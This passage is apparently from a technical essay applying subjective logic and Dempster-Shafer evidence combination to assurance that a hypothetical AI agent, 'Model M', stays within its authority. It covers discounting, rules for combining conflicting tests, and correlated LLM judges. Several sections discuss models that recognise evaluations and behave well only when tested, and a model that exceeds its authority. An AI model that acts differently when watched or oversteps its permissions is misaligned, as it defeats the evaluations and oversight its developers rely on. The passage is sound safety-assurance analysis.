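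$W$, usually 2, sets how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty. Each such opinion corresponds to a *Beta distribution*, a curve that shows how probable each possible success rate is. Its two parameters are $r+aW$ and $s+(1-a)W$. With $a=0.5$ and $W=2$, the expected value is $(r+1)/(r+s+2)$, which is the success rate after adding one success and one failure to the count of past cases.

Test A has 500 successes and no failures, so $b$ is 500/502, or 0.996. Because the counts are of single tasks, this is the developer's belief that M will get through the next tempting task without a violation, not that M is safe. For a belief about M's violation rate, the developer has to use the Beta distribution, which gives a probability of 99.3% that the rate on tempting tasks is below 1 in 100, but only 39% that it is below 1 in 1,000.

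### A test on traffic signs

In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) made an early attempt to apply these ideas to machine-learning metrics. They trained an image classifier on German traffic signs and focused on construction signs, because a car on a highway should return control to the driver when it reaches a construction site. The classifier recognised 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test set, a recall of 98%. As an opinion, this is (0.975, 0.021, 0.004), and the Beta distribution gives a 95% interval for recall of 95.6% to 99.1%.

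They then discounted this opinion by an opinion about the source, which they call *trust discounting*. It multiplies belief and disbelief by the belief that the source is trustworthy and moves everything else to uncertainty, so it works like the discounting formula above. Their first discount was for calibration, meaning how well the classifier's stated confidence matched its accuracy. This widened the interval to between 94% and 99.4%. (They print an uncertainty of 0.0002 for the calibration opinion, but their own formula gives 2/482, or 0.004. Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, a summary of the work by the institute where Herd did it, gives about 95% for the lower end.)

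The second discount was for data coverage, the share of specified driving conditions that the test images include. Herd and Burton tried a range of values for it rather than measuring it. The lower end of the interval stayed at 94% when coverage was nearly perfect, but fell to 91% at 99% coverage and 70% at 90% coverage. They conclude that a cautious user should assume a recall of at most 94%.

The calibration step is questionable. Herd and Burton argue that poor calibration can bias the recall by causing misclassifications, but the ten misses already include every construction sign that the classifier got wrong. Coverage is a better reason for a discount because it concerns the link between test images and real roads.

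Turning a discounted opinion back into a Beta distribution also makes doubt about the link look like sampling error. At 90% coverage, the opinion has as much uncertainty as a test with fewer than 20 images. Test A's discounted opinion about S, (0.60, 0, 0.40), has the same Beta distribution as three successes and no failures. A reader who sees only the curve might ask for more trials, which would not reduce the doubt about the link. Herd and Burton say that someone still has to check how well these distributions match the real statistical uncertainty.

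### Conditional deduction

Discounting describes what follows if the link holds and treats everything else as ignorance. Sometimes the developer knows more than that. If M turned out to overstep often in tempting tasks, that would count against S, although S could still be true if such tasks are rare in practice. *Conditional deduction* uses this knowledge by asking for an opinion about the target in both cases, when the proxy claim is true and when it is false. With $x$ for the proxy claim and $y$ for the target, it extends the ordinary law of total probability to opinions:

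$$P(y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)+P(\text{not }x)\,P(y\mid\text{not }x)$$

Suppose the developer thinks S has a probability of 0.8 if M's rate on tempting tasks is below 1 in 100, and 0.2 otherwise. After 500 clean tasks, the proxy claim has a probability of about 0.99, so the probability of S is 0.80 and the 0.2 estimate hardly affects it. After only 100 clean tasks, the proxy claim has a probability of about 0.64, and the probability of S is 0.58. The 0.2 estimate is therefore worth careful thought mainly when the proxy claim is in doubt.

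Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, applied deduction to a similar traffic-sign classifier. Their proxy claim is that the camera is working within its specified conditions. If it is, the classifier should recognise construction signs, and they support this with 500 signs recognised and ten missed. If it isn't, other safeguards should detect this and switch the function off. Herd et al. assume no information about whether such safeguards exist.

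| Claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera assumptions hold | 0.874 | 0.051 | 0.075 | 0.91 |
| The function is safe if they hold | 0.977 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.98 |
| The function is safe if they fail | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The function is safe | 0.890 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 0.98 |

The last figure looks too high. Putting the expected probabilities from the first three rows into the law of total probability gives 0.91 × 0.98 + 0.09 × 0.50, or about 0.94. The difference comes from the base rate. A belief of 0.890 and an uncertainty of 0.092 give an expected probability of 0.98 only if the base rate is also about 0.98. That is the value we get by requiring the base rate to agree with the two conditional opinions:

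$$a_y=a_x\,(b_1+a_y u_1)+(1-a_x)(b_2+a_y u_2)$$

Here subscript 1 refers to the opinion for a true proxy claim, subscript 2 refers to the opinion for a false one, and $a_x$ is 0.5. Because the second opinion is pure uncertainty, the first determines the answer, and complete ignorance about the safeguards has almost no effect on it.

The same rule would give a worse result for Test A if the link opinion were (0.6, 0, 0.4) and there were no opinion about S when the proxy claim is false. The base rate and expected probability of S would both be 1, because nothing in Test A counts against S and the rule would therefore count all the uncertainty towards S. A developer who uses deduction should therefore set the base rate of the target claim separately, or report the belief and uncertainty without an expected value.

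Herd and colleagues also word one claim too strongly. They say the classifier should recognise *each* construction sign, and support this with a recall of 98%, but the classifier missed ten signs, so the claim is false as written. The opinion they calculate is about the proportion of signs that the classifier recognises. The same confusion between single trials and rates arises for Test A.

### Different situations and evidence after release

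Deduction also works with more than two cases. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide a system's operating conditions into situations, such as combinations of rain, wind and time of day, and keep a separate opinion about safety in each. They then combine these opinions according to how often each situation occurs.

For Model M, the situations could be short tasks and long ones. Suppose 5% of customers' tasks take longer than anything in Test A. The opinion for those long tasks is pure uncertainty, because the developer never tested any. Even if the clean results carried over perfectly to short tasks, the belief that a random task will be free of violations would be only 0.95 × 0.996, or about 0.95. S requires 0.999, and almost all of the shortfall comes from the untested tasks.

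Some evidence only arrives after release. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to update an opinion while a system is running. The study used a driving simulator and a traffic-cone detector that had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in earlier tests. For each window of ten video frames, a monitor counts the bad frames, meaning those in which the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. A window with no bad frames gives an opinion of (0.83, 0, 0.17) about the monitored condition, and a window with two gives (0.67, 0.17, 0.17).

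The method adds each window's counts to the existing evidence, then moves some belief to disbelief if there were violations. In the simulations, belief dropped at once after a violation and recovered slowly. Each violation in effect counts twice, so the final belief is no longer a plain estimate of how well the detector works. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues chose this because they value a quick response above an exact Bayesian update. That choice makes sense for an alarm, but a developer who wants to know M's violation rate should keep the raw counts as well.

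The method also assumes that the windows are independent, which the researchers hope to relax. The simulator supplies the true position of every cone, but for M, someone would have to read the logs to find out whether an action was unauthorised.

### Choosing a link probability

All of these methods depend heavily on a number like the 0.6 for Test A. If earlier cases exist, the developer can start from how often similar links held in them. Otherwise experts have to supply the number, and the wording of the question strongly affects their answer.

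The probability of S given that M oversteps in fewer than 1 in 100 tempting tasks should not be used as the link probability, because it includes cases in which the test was a poor guide and S happened to be true anyway. An expert might put it at 0.85, partly because of a general impression that M is well made. Using that figure as the link probability would credit Test A with support that came from elsewhere, and the developer might then count the same impression again for Test B.

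For discounting, it is better to estimate the probability that all the assumptions behind the link are true, in which case the result would establish S. The developer can assess the assumptions one at a time, each on the condition that the earlier ones hold. An expert might give 0.95 for the construct, 0.85 for the inputs, 0.80 for carry-over and 0.93 for scoring, for a product of 0.60. Because each number is conditional on the ones before it, the assumptions don't have to be independent. A critic can also dispute one number, such as the 0.80 for carry-over, without rejecting the whole estimate.

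Suppose that, of ten earlier agents that passed a similar test, seven turned out to be safe and three unsafe. The three unsafe agents are evidence for U, but discounting would move their share to ignorance. Subjective logic can keep this evidence in a conditional opinion of (0.58, 0.25, 0.17) about S for agents that pass.

Shafer suggests judging the strength of evidence by comparing it with a scale of simple cases, such as witnesses who are reliable with a known probability. He used this method to judge which part of his house was built first. He gave a score of 0.98 to the support that a concrete footing provided for one claim, because the footing seemed continuous with the floor, and 0.08 to the support from a neighbour's opinion about the building's original use. He acknowledges that such scores rest on things like visual impressions and his sense of the neighbour's reliability. An expert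 could do the same for Test A by asking whether its link deserves more or less trust than a witness who is right six times in ten.

It isn't obvious that people can do this well. In *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, Curley (2007) had people express the effect of one to three pieces of evidence as belief functions, but the cases were hypothetical legal ones. Judging a link for an AI agent also takes technical knowledge that a legal case does not. Words may be easier to give than numbers. Herd, Zacchi and Burton converted "very likely true with high confidence" into the camera opinion of (0.874, 0.051, 0.075). The expert supplied only the words, so the three decimal places come from the conversion.

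Experts will also be unsure of the link probability. Suppose they think it is between 0.4 and 0.8. The mass that Test A puts on S is then between 0.40 and 0.79. If their uncertainty is symmetric around 0.6, the average mass is still 0.60, because the discounting formula is linear in $\lambda$. For one test, averaging therefore gives the same mass whether the estimate of 0.6 is vague or well supported.

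To keep the difference visible, the developer can state the link as an opinion too. A link probability between 0.4 and 0.8 becomes a belief of 0.4 that the link holds, a disbelief of 0.2, and an uncertainty of 0.4. Trust discounting uses only the belief, so the mass on S falls to 0.40 and ignorance rises to 0.60. This is more cautious than using the average of 0.6. It also gives the developer a reason to look for evidence that the link holds, since such evidence would raise the belief even if the best guess stayed at 0.6.

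## Combining results that disagree

Tests A and B assign masses of 0.60 and 0.50 to S, while Test C assigns 0.70 to U. Most rules for combining such results start by multiplying the masses, but they differ in where they put the mass that falls on contradictory combinations, such as S from Test A with U from Test C.

### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule takes every pair of sets, one from each source, and multiplies their masses. The product goes to the answers that the two sets have in common. If they have none, the product counts as *conflict*. Dividing everything else by one minus the conflict makes the masses sum to one again. With $K$ for the conflict, and $E$ and $F$ for sets that carry mass in the two sources,

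$$m_{12}(X)=\frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{E\cap F=X}m_1(E)\,m_2(F),\qquad K=\sum_{E\cap F=\emptyset}m_1(E)\,m_2(F)$$

*Evidence as Opinions of Experts* (Hummel and Landy, 1986) describes Dempster's rule in terms of panels of experts. Each source is a panel, and each expert on it has a list of answers that he or she considers possible. Every possible pair of experts, one from each panel, forms a committee, which keeps only the answers on both lists. Dempster's rule drops the committees that have no answers left and reports what share of the remaining committees holds each list of answers.

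The rule requires the sources to be independent and to address the same set of answers. They must also be reliable, since the rule keeps only the answers they have in common, which Sentz and Ferson consider appropriate when every source can be trusted. The conflict must be less than 1, or the formula divides by zero. Daniel, in a paper on combining beliefs, lists independence, reliability and conflict among the points that people often misunderstand.

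For Model M, discounting has already allowed for unreliable tests. Independence is more doubtful, because A and B could both fail if M recognises a test, but suppose for now that they are independent. Combining A and B then gives:

| | B: S (0.50) | B: ignorance (0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| **A: S (0.60)** | S: 0.30 | S: 0.30 |
| **A: ignorance (0.40)** | S: 0.20 | ignorance: 0.20 |

The belief in S is 0.80 and the ignorance is 0.20. The tests do not conflict, because neither supports U. S lacks support only if both tests are uninformative, which has a probability of 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20.

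Adding Test C changes this considerably:

| | C: U (0.70) | C: ignorance (0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| **A and B: S (0.80)** | conflict: 0.56 | S: 0.24 |
| **A and B: ignorance (0.20)** | U: 0.14 | ignorance: 0.06 |

Conflict now accounts for 0.56 of the mass. Dividing the other three cells by their total, 0.44, gives 0.545 for S, 0.318 for U and 0.136 for ignorance. The belief in S drops from 0.80 to 0.545, and its plausibility drops from 1 to 0.68.

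### Other ways to treat the conflict

Ronald Yager objected to the rescaling because he thought we know less when sources contradict each other. He proposed a rule that moves the conflict to ignorance instead. For Model M, this leaves 0.24 on S and 0.14 on U, and raises ignorance to 0.06 + 0.56 = 0.62. S then has a belief of 0.24 and a plausibility of 0.86. The developer learns very little from so wide a range.

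Philippe Smets preferred to leave the conflict as mass on the *empty set*, the set that contains no answers. According to *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009), he justified this by treating the list of answers as possibly incomplete. That justification doesn't apply to S and U, since one of them must be true. But the 0.56 is still a useful warning that some assumption behind the tests is probably wrong, and Dempster's rescaling hides it.

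Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed a rule that treats each contradiction separately. When two sources support sets of answers that don't overlap, the rule assigns the product of their masses to the union of those sets. They reasoned that at least one of the sources is probably right. When S and U are the only possible answers, their union is the whole set, so the rule gives the same result as Yager's.

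| Rule | S | U | Ignorance | Empty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.545 | 0.318 | 0.136 | 0 |
| Yager | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Smets | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

Sentz and Ferson also describe a family of rules by Toshiyuki Inagaki, in which a parameter $k$ controls how much of the conflict goes to ignorance. Setting $k$ to 0 gives Yager's rule, and in this example setting it to about 2.27 gives Dempster's. With $k$ halfway between these values, S gets 0.39, U gets 0.23 and ignorance gets 0.38. Sentz and Ferson found no well-justified procedure for choosing $k$, but they suggest trying many values when it isn't clear which rule fits. The developer could do this to see whether the release decision depends on the choice of rule.

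How to handle conflicting results may also depend on which mistake would be worse. Pinto Prieto, de Haan and Özgün (2023), in *A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence*, compare two cars with the same sensors. A fully autonomous car should stop at the slightest evidence of danger, even if other evidence contradicts it. A car that assists a human driver should sound an alarm only when nothing contradicts the evidence of danger, because frequent false alarms are distracting. Their model can therefore calculate different degrees of belief from the same evidence, depending on what the user requires of that evidence.

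### When the order matters

The order of the tests doesn't affect the result under either Dempster's rule or Smets's. Hummel and Landy show that the rescaling in Dempster's rule can be done after the last source is combined, so an analyst can keep the conflict visible throughout without changing the final result.

With Yager's rule, the order of combination can matter a great deal. Suppose the developer combines A with C first and adds B afterwards. Combining A and C gives 0.18 for S, 0.28 for U, 0.12 for ignorance and 0.42 for conflict. The rule adds the conflict to ignorance, and adding B then moves half of all the ignorance, including that 0.42, to S.

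| Order under Yager's rule | S | U | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B first, then C | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| A and C first, then B | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| B and C first, then A | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

The belief in S nearly doubles although the evidence is the same. With two answers, Dubois and Prade's rule has the same problem.

The remedy is to multiply the masses of all the sources first and move the conflict to ignorance only at the end. For Model M, this gives the first row of the table. *Quasi-Associative Operations in the Combination of Evidence* (Yager, 1987) describes a class of calculations that work like this. An ordinary average is another example. Averaging an old average with a new number gives the wrong answer, but anyone who has kept the total and the count can update it correctly. A developer who uses Yager's rule therefore has to keep the unconverted masses in case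 another test comes in.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Critics of Dempster's rule usually start with an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh's 1984 review of Shafer's book. Zadeh returned to the theory in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986).

Two doctors examine a patient. The first gives a probability of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The second gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and its combined weight is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides the tumour's 0.0001 by the 0.0001 that remains. This gives the tumour a belief of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

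The result would be the same if each doctor had given the tumour one chance in a million, or if each had given 0.9 to their favoured diagnosis and 0.1 to the tumour. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* and *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* work through the second case with several rules. The table adds a simple average.

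| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Remaining mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 on the empty set |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 on all three diagnoses together |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.81 on {meningitis, concussion}, 0.09 on each other pair |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | None |

Dubois and Prade's rule does best here. It puts most of the mass on "meningitis or concussion" and gives the tumour a plausibility of only 0.19, whereas Yager's rule leaves all three diagnoses fully plausible. Sentz and Ferson also point out an oddity in Yager's rule. With the original numbers, it gives the tumour a belief of 0.0001, far below the 0.01 that both doctors gave it.

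Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that the doctors claimed a certainty they didn't have. The first doctor gave concussion a mass of zero and assigned no mass to ignorance, which amounts to calling concussion impossible. The second doctor did the same for meningitis. If both doctors are right about what they ruled out, the patient must have a tumour, however unlikely it seemed at first. The conclusion looks absurd because we don't believe either doctor could be so sure.

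Discounting supports this reply. The table shows Dempster's rule with the original numbers after discounting both doctors equally.

| Reliability of each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99.99% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | <0.001 |
| 99.9% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | <0.001 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

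A 1% doubt about each doctor is enough to remove the paradox. But the table also shows how fragile the result is when the doubt is smaller. Belief in the tumour changes from 0.34 to 0.06 as reliability falls from 99.99% to 99.9%, and nobody could estimate a doctor's reliability that precisely. (Model M's links have probabilities between 0.54 and 0.7, so its results are far from this region.)

Another option is to keep Dempster's rule and set up the problem differently. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a software package for belief functions, does this with a small network of linked claims. This gives the tumour a plausibility of about 0.02 and the other two diagnoses 0.99 each, the same result as a rule that assumes only that at least one doctor is right.

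Other critics think the rule itself is at fault. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, objects that a well-known defence by Haenni solves a modified example rather than Zadeh's own. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts that discounting can improve the inputs, but argues that the problem remains whenever the conflict is still high afterwards. These objections are correct but limited. If the doctors' evidence really supports the original masses, Dempster's rule does conclude that the patient has a tumour. The disagreement is over whether any real evidence could justify such masses.

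In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the matter by designing a circuit with three lamps, one for each diagnosis, and two branches, one for each doctor. With only the first branch on, the "meningitis" lamp drew 90% of the current and the "tumour" lamp 10%. With only the second on, the "concussion" lamp drew 90% and the "tumour" lamp 10%. With both on, circuit-simulation software gave about 45% each to "meningitis" and "concussion" and 10% to "tumour". Dempster's rule would give 100% to "tumour".

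This experiment is not persuasive. Currents from two branches add up, so the circuit was bound to match an average. It shows how two currents divide among three lamps, but the doctors disagree about a single illness the patient either has or doesn't have. Averaging also works poorly when sources agree. Averaging Tests A and B would give S a mass of 0.55, less than Test A alone gives it.

Dezert and colleagues make a better argument with another example, in which one source has no effect. Suppose the first doctor puts 0.6 on meningitis and 0.4 on {meningitis, concussion}. The second doctor puts 0.8 on a tumour, 0.1 on {meningitis, concussion} and 0.1 on ignorance. Dempster's rule returns exactly the first doctor's masses. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* calls this "dictatorial power".

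The cause is again a mass of zero. The first doctor has ruled out a tumour, and the second gives no evidence for choosing between meningitis and concussion. The same thing could happen with Model M if the developer skipped discounting. If Test A put a mass of 1 on S, the combined belief in S would stay at 1 whatever mass below 1 Test C put on U. A developer who uses Dempster's rule should therefore assign some mass to ignorance for every test unless its result logically rules out an answer.

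The dispute continues. *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) uses an example like Zadeh's to argue for a new rule.

### Lohn's two experts

Lohn applied Dempster's and Yager's rules to the opinions of two hypothetical experts on AI risk. One is 15% certain of a catastrophe and the other 20%. The results depend heavily on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

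| Meaning of the remainder | Conflict | Dempster: belief, plausibility | Yager: belief, plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0 | 0.32, 1 | 0.32, 1 |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | 0.29 | 0.042, 0.042 | 0.03, 0.32 |
| The same certainty, but each expert is only 30% reliable | 0.026 | 0.078, 0.58 | 0.076, 0.59 |

In the second row, Dempster's rule gives a lower figure than either expert did, because it treats them as two independent sources of evidence against a catastrophe. Yager's rule gives an even lower belief but a much higher plausibility. A policymaker who looks only at plausibility would see 4% under Dempster's rule and 32% under Yager's. Lohn suggests that Yager's rule may be the better choice if the experts disagree because each has only some of the relevant information.

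After discounting, the rules give almost the same result because little conflict is left. Under Dempster's rule, whether that result is 0.32 or 0.042 depends entirely on what the remainder means. If the sources are experts, an analyst can find this out by asking them how strong the evidence against a catastrophe is. For a safety test, the developer has to work out whether the result is evidence against the claim or merely fails to support it.

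### Finding the cause of a conflict

Lohn's second row also shows that conflict is a poor measure of disagreement. His experts are only five percentage points apart, yet their conflict is 0.29. Two experts who both assign 0.5 to each answer agree exactly, and their conflict is 0.5. Model M's conflict of 0.56, however, comes entirely from tests that support opposite conclusions, because no single test supports both answers.

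There is also no natural threshold for too much conflict. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* questions accepting a result with a conflict of 0.6999 but rejecting one with 0.7001. Sentz and Ferson think it matters more whether the conflict is relevant to the decision. In their example, two sensors cover mostly different areas, and the task is to rank all the detected targets by priority. The sensors conflict because they detect different targets, so ignoring the conflict does no harm.

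For Model M, the conflict directly affects the decision, and the developer should look for its cause before choosing a rule. The tests may address different claims. Suppose Tests A and B used only short tasks, while Test C was a long project. M could easily be safe in short tasks and unsafe in long ones, in which case the results don't contradict each other. The developer could split S into a claim about short tasks, which A and B would support, and a claim about long tasks, which C would count against. That would be more useful than a belief of 0.545 in a claim that mixes the two, since the developer could release M for short tasks only.

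If the tests do address the same claim, at least one link may be wrong. The conflict of 0.56 is the probability that Test C and at least one of Tests A and B are sound, if each test is judged separately. This is impossible because S and U can't both be true. Dempster's rule removes these cases, which implicitly lowers each test's probability of being sound.

| Test | Probability that it is sound, before combining | After combining |
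|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Test C loses the most because two tests have results that conflict with its result. The developer should ask whether that is reasonable, since testers reproduced the violation and two clean results may not be a good reason to think its conditions are rare in real use. If A and B could be wrong for the same reason, the drop is too large.

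The developer would do better to check the link directly, by searching the usage logs of an earlier product for the conditions that caused the violation. A few days of this could change the answer far more than switching from one rule to another. If the conditions are very rare, the link probability for Test C might fall to 0.2, and Dempster's rule would then give 0.76 for S and 0.05 for U. If they occur in 1 in 200 tasks, and M oversteps in half of those, the violation rate is 1 in 400, which is well above the threshold. The link probability might then be 0.98, and the rule would give 0.07 for S and 0.91 for U.

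A reproduced failure may also refute the claim outright. If the developer had claimed that M *never* exceeds its authority, one confirmed violation would disprove the claim, whatever the other tests found. Test C would put a mass of 1 on the negation, and Dempster's rule would correctly give the negation a belief of 1. Yager's rule would give it only 0.20 and assign the rest to ignorance. A simple average of the three tests would give 0.33 to the negation and 0.37 to the false claim. The results don't need to be combined in such a case, and the developer should withdraw or narrow the claim.

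S allows some violations, so Test C alone doesn't refute it. But the developer can't settle the question by counting two clean results against one violation. If M oversteps whenever certain conditions arise, clean results under other conditions don't change that. If the developer retrains M to remove the fault, all three tests describe an older version. Rerunning only Test C would show whether the fault is gone, but not whether the retraining caused new violations in the kinds of task that Tests A and B covered.

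## When evaluations share a source of error

Dempster's rule combined tests A and B into a belief of 0.80 in S by treating them as independent. If both can fail for the same reason, such as M recognising that it is being tested, they will fail together more often than the rule assumes, and 0.80 is too high.

### Independent samples and distinct evidence

Suppose the developer repeats Test A with 500 new tasks and M passes again. The two samples are statistically independent, because luck in one has no effect on the other. Dempster's rule would combine the two masses of 0.60 on S into 1 − 0.40² = 0.84. But a single test of 1,000 tasks puts only 0.60 on S, and splitting it into halves adds no evidence, because both halves rely on the same link and are uninformative if it fails.

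Dempster's rule instead requires *distinct bodies of evidence*. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, explains this as meaning that "no elementary item of evidence should be counted twice". He repeats Dempster's examples, in which non-overlapping random samples from a population are distinct and the opinions of people with overlapping experience are not. Whether two samples are distinct also depends on the question. The two halves of Test A are distinct evidence about M's violation rate on tempting tasks, but not about S.

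Subjective logic makes the same distinction. According to *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), two opinions are independent if the evidence behind them does not overlap, whereas statistical independence is a relation between random variables.

### What tests can have in common

The table lists some sources of error that Tests A and B might share. The elicitation team is the group that tries to bring out the bad behaviour.

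| Shared source | How both tests could miss a fault | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt templates | Both describe risky situations in similar words, and M is careful only with that wording | Reword a sample of the tasks |
| Automated judge | The judge overlooks the same kind of violation in both sets of logs | Plant violations in both sets |
| Elicitation team | The same people fail to think of the same tactic | Have a second team start from scratch |
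| Training data | M learned the expected behaviour from published copies of the tests | Write new tasks and keep them private |
| Test recognition | M behaves better when it recognises a test | Compare the results with logs of real use |

(Related prompts within one test cause the same problem on a smaller scale.) These faults mostly hide violations, so they weaken Tests A and B much more than Test C.

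Test recognition is probably the hardest shared source of error to remove, because M may recognise a test whoever runs it and whatever judge scores it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to measure it in six models by training a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, to separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. At the best layer of every model, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7. Given one prompt of each kind, it would therefore rank the evaluation prompt higher more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations contain information about the difference, but a probe can't show whether that information affects the model's behaviour.

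Counting how often models mention a test in their visible reasoning gives a much lower figure. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such mentions were extremely rare in its own tests, but treats this as a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without saying so. The paper also cites an Anthropic experiment that suppressed this kind of recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

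Any such measurement depends on the method. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the choice of model that generated the deployment transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance and could change which models ranked as best at recognising tests. Prompts that worked well for measuring this ability in one model performed close to chance on others. So the developer shouldn't use another model's recognition rate as an estimate for M.

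Even a modest chance of recognition limits what clean results can show. Let $g$ be the probability that an unsafe M recognises every test and behaves well throughout, and let $d$ be the probability that each test would otherwise catch it. If M is unsafe, the probability that it passes $n$ tests is

$$g+(1-g)(1-d)^n$$

With $g$ at 0.2, the probability that an unsafe model passes every test never falls below 0.2. Even if a safe model always passes, a clean record can therefore raise the odds that the model is safe by at most a factor of five, however many tests the developer runs.

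### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to judge the output of another, and sometimes use a panel of judges to reduce errors. Two studies from 2026 found that such panels provide much less evidence than their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

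On 1,000 items from the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula for the effective sample size of related prompts also applies to judges, so the nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the roughly 94% that Kohli's simulation predicted for independent judges. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, whereas a unanimous answer from independent judges would almost always be right. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual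 and predicted accuracy. People often disagree about these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only about two independent judges in comparing pairs of responses from RewardBench, a more conventional benchmark.

Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared several panels on choosing the better of two responses. The table shows their results for the same 400 RewardBench pairs.

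| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, two prompt styles each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of items. The second judge would catch only about 40% of the first judge's mistakes, instead of 92% if their errors were independent. The three frontier judges still had the most accurate majority vote, so a larger effective number does not guarantee better decisions.

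The average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. They recommend checking judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers. For M, the developer could plant the same violations in the logs of Tests A and B and count how often two judges miss the same one.

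Counting every judge's vote as a separate observation can change a study's conclusion. In one category of questions, Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 response pairs and tested whether the judges preferred the reference response. The result was statistically significant in 79% of samples when they counted each vote as an observation, but in only 52% when they counted each pair as one.

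### Counting only the stronger result

If the developer knows that Tests A and B overlap but not by how much, one remedy is Denœux's *cautious rule*. For tests that support a single answer, the rule is simple. Let $w$ be the mass that a test leaves on ignorance, which is 0.40 for A and 0.50 for B. Dempster's rule multiplies these numbers, and the cautious rule takes the smaller one:

$$w_{\text{Dempster}}=0.40\times0.50=0.20,\qquad w_{\text{cautious}}=\min(0.40,\,0.50)=0.40$$

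The belief in S is one minus the result, so it falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the same as for Test A alone. Combining a test with itself changes nothing, however often the developer repeats the calculation. Applying Dempster's rule to this result and Test C then gives 0.310 for S, 0.483 for U and 0.207 for ignorance. (Using the cautious rule for all three tests and then rescaling gives the same answer, because the rule discards only repeated support for the same conclusion.)

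Denœux shows that when two sources share some evidence, his cautious rule avoids counting the shared part twice but also discards some evidence that isn't shared. Suppose the shared evidence leaves a weight of 0.5 on ignorance, and separate evidence multiplies this by 0.8 for one source and 0.9 for the other. The correct result is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The cautious rule takes the smaller of the two sources' weights, 0.40 and 0.45, so it ignores the weaker source's separate evidence.

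Despite its name, the cautious rule can give an answer more belief than Dempster's rule does when the evidence is more complicated. In one of Denœux's examples, the first source puts 0.4 on {a, b}, 0.4 on {b, c} and 0.2 on ignorance. The second does the same with {b, d} and {b, e}. Dempster's rule gives b a belief of 0.64, and the cautious rule gives it 0.80. This can't happen with Tests A and B, because each supports only one set of answers.

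### The cost of counting each source once

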